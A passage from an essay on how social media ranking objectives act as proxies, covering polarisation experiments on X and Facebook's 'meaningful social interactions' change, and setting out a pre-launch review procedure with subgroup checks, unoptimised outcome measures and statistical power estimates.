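The second employee had the better argument. A company's ranking of posts has political effects even if the company refuses to consider them, as the experiment on X's existing algorithm shows. This justifies examining those effects, but not choosing which attitudes people should have and ranking posts to produce them.

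Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict more constructive, not to eliminate it or enforce agreement. That goal is more defensible than warmth, but their main index measures warmth, which may be a poor proxy for constructive conflict. They acknowledge that some scholars find little connection between affective polarisation and support for undemocratic behaviour or violence. Their own rankings reduced affective polarisation without detectably changing support for violence.

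A system that directly minimised polarisation would also do so in bad ways. Like bridging, it could bury accurate reports of a party's misconduct, and it could also make people disillusioned with their own side. It is safer to choose content by standards that a company could defend to the people whose posts it moves, such as demoting threats and insults whoever writes them, and to measure attitudes only as a check. Applying such standards still takes judgement. Piccardi and colleagues' list of eight features includes support for undemocratic candidates, so someone has to decide which candidates are undemocratic. The researchers detected no difference in the effects on Democrats and Republicans, which is reassuring but doesn't show that each label was fair.

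### A procedure for a reviewer

Before launch, anyone reviewing a new objective should write down what it is for, how to tell whether it worked without looking at the proxy, and who is likely to lose. Facebook foresaw that publishers would lose traffic but doesn't seem to have planned for the possibility that users' feeds would get worse. Listing the expected losers by age might have exposed the flaw in the British liver score before it affected younger patients.

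The reviewer should then measure things that the system does not optimise. A company that hid toxic posts and measured only toxicity would call the change a success even if its users had become lonelier. For a feed, these measures should include what people say they want to see, as in the audit by Milli and colleagues, along with mental health, knowledge and the effects on people who don't use the platform. At least one of them should stay out of the ranking formula permanently, because a measure can go wrong once the system starts to maximise it, as comments did.

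Averages can hide harm to a minority. If 80% of users gain 0.1 and 20% lose 0.3, the average is a gain of 0.02. The reviewer should look at groups separately, as Epstein and colleagues did when they found that X's algorithm fitted Democrats' values worse than Republicans'. But in a test of twenty groups, chance alone will make about one appear to be harmed, so the reviewer should list the groups in advance and repeat the test for any surprising result. Makers need a separate test, since their response depends on how many users get the new ranking. A company could introduce it in some regions before others, much as the Danish job-advice trial did, and see whether publishers there begin to write differently.

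Finally, the reviewer should state which result would reverse the decision and check that the test is large enough to detect it. If the study simply compares final survey scores, it needs about 700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, the size of the harm in the toxicity trial. For an effect of 0.027 standard deviations, it needs about 21,500 in each group. Surveying people beforehand as well reduces these numbers, but finding no significant harm among a few hundred users is still weak evidence that the objective is harmless.

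Facebook did have a rule of this kind in 2020, but it was the wrong one, because under it Facebook would drop a fix that materially reduced "meaningful social interactions". Under a rule that matched the original aim, Facebook would have committed in January 2018 to restoring the old ranking if users' ratings of their feeds fell by more than a stated amount, even if comments increased. The surveys that summer might then have led Facebook to end the experiment within a year.
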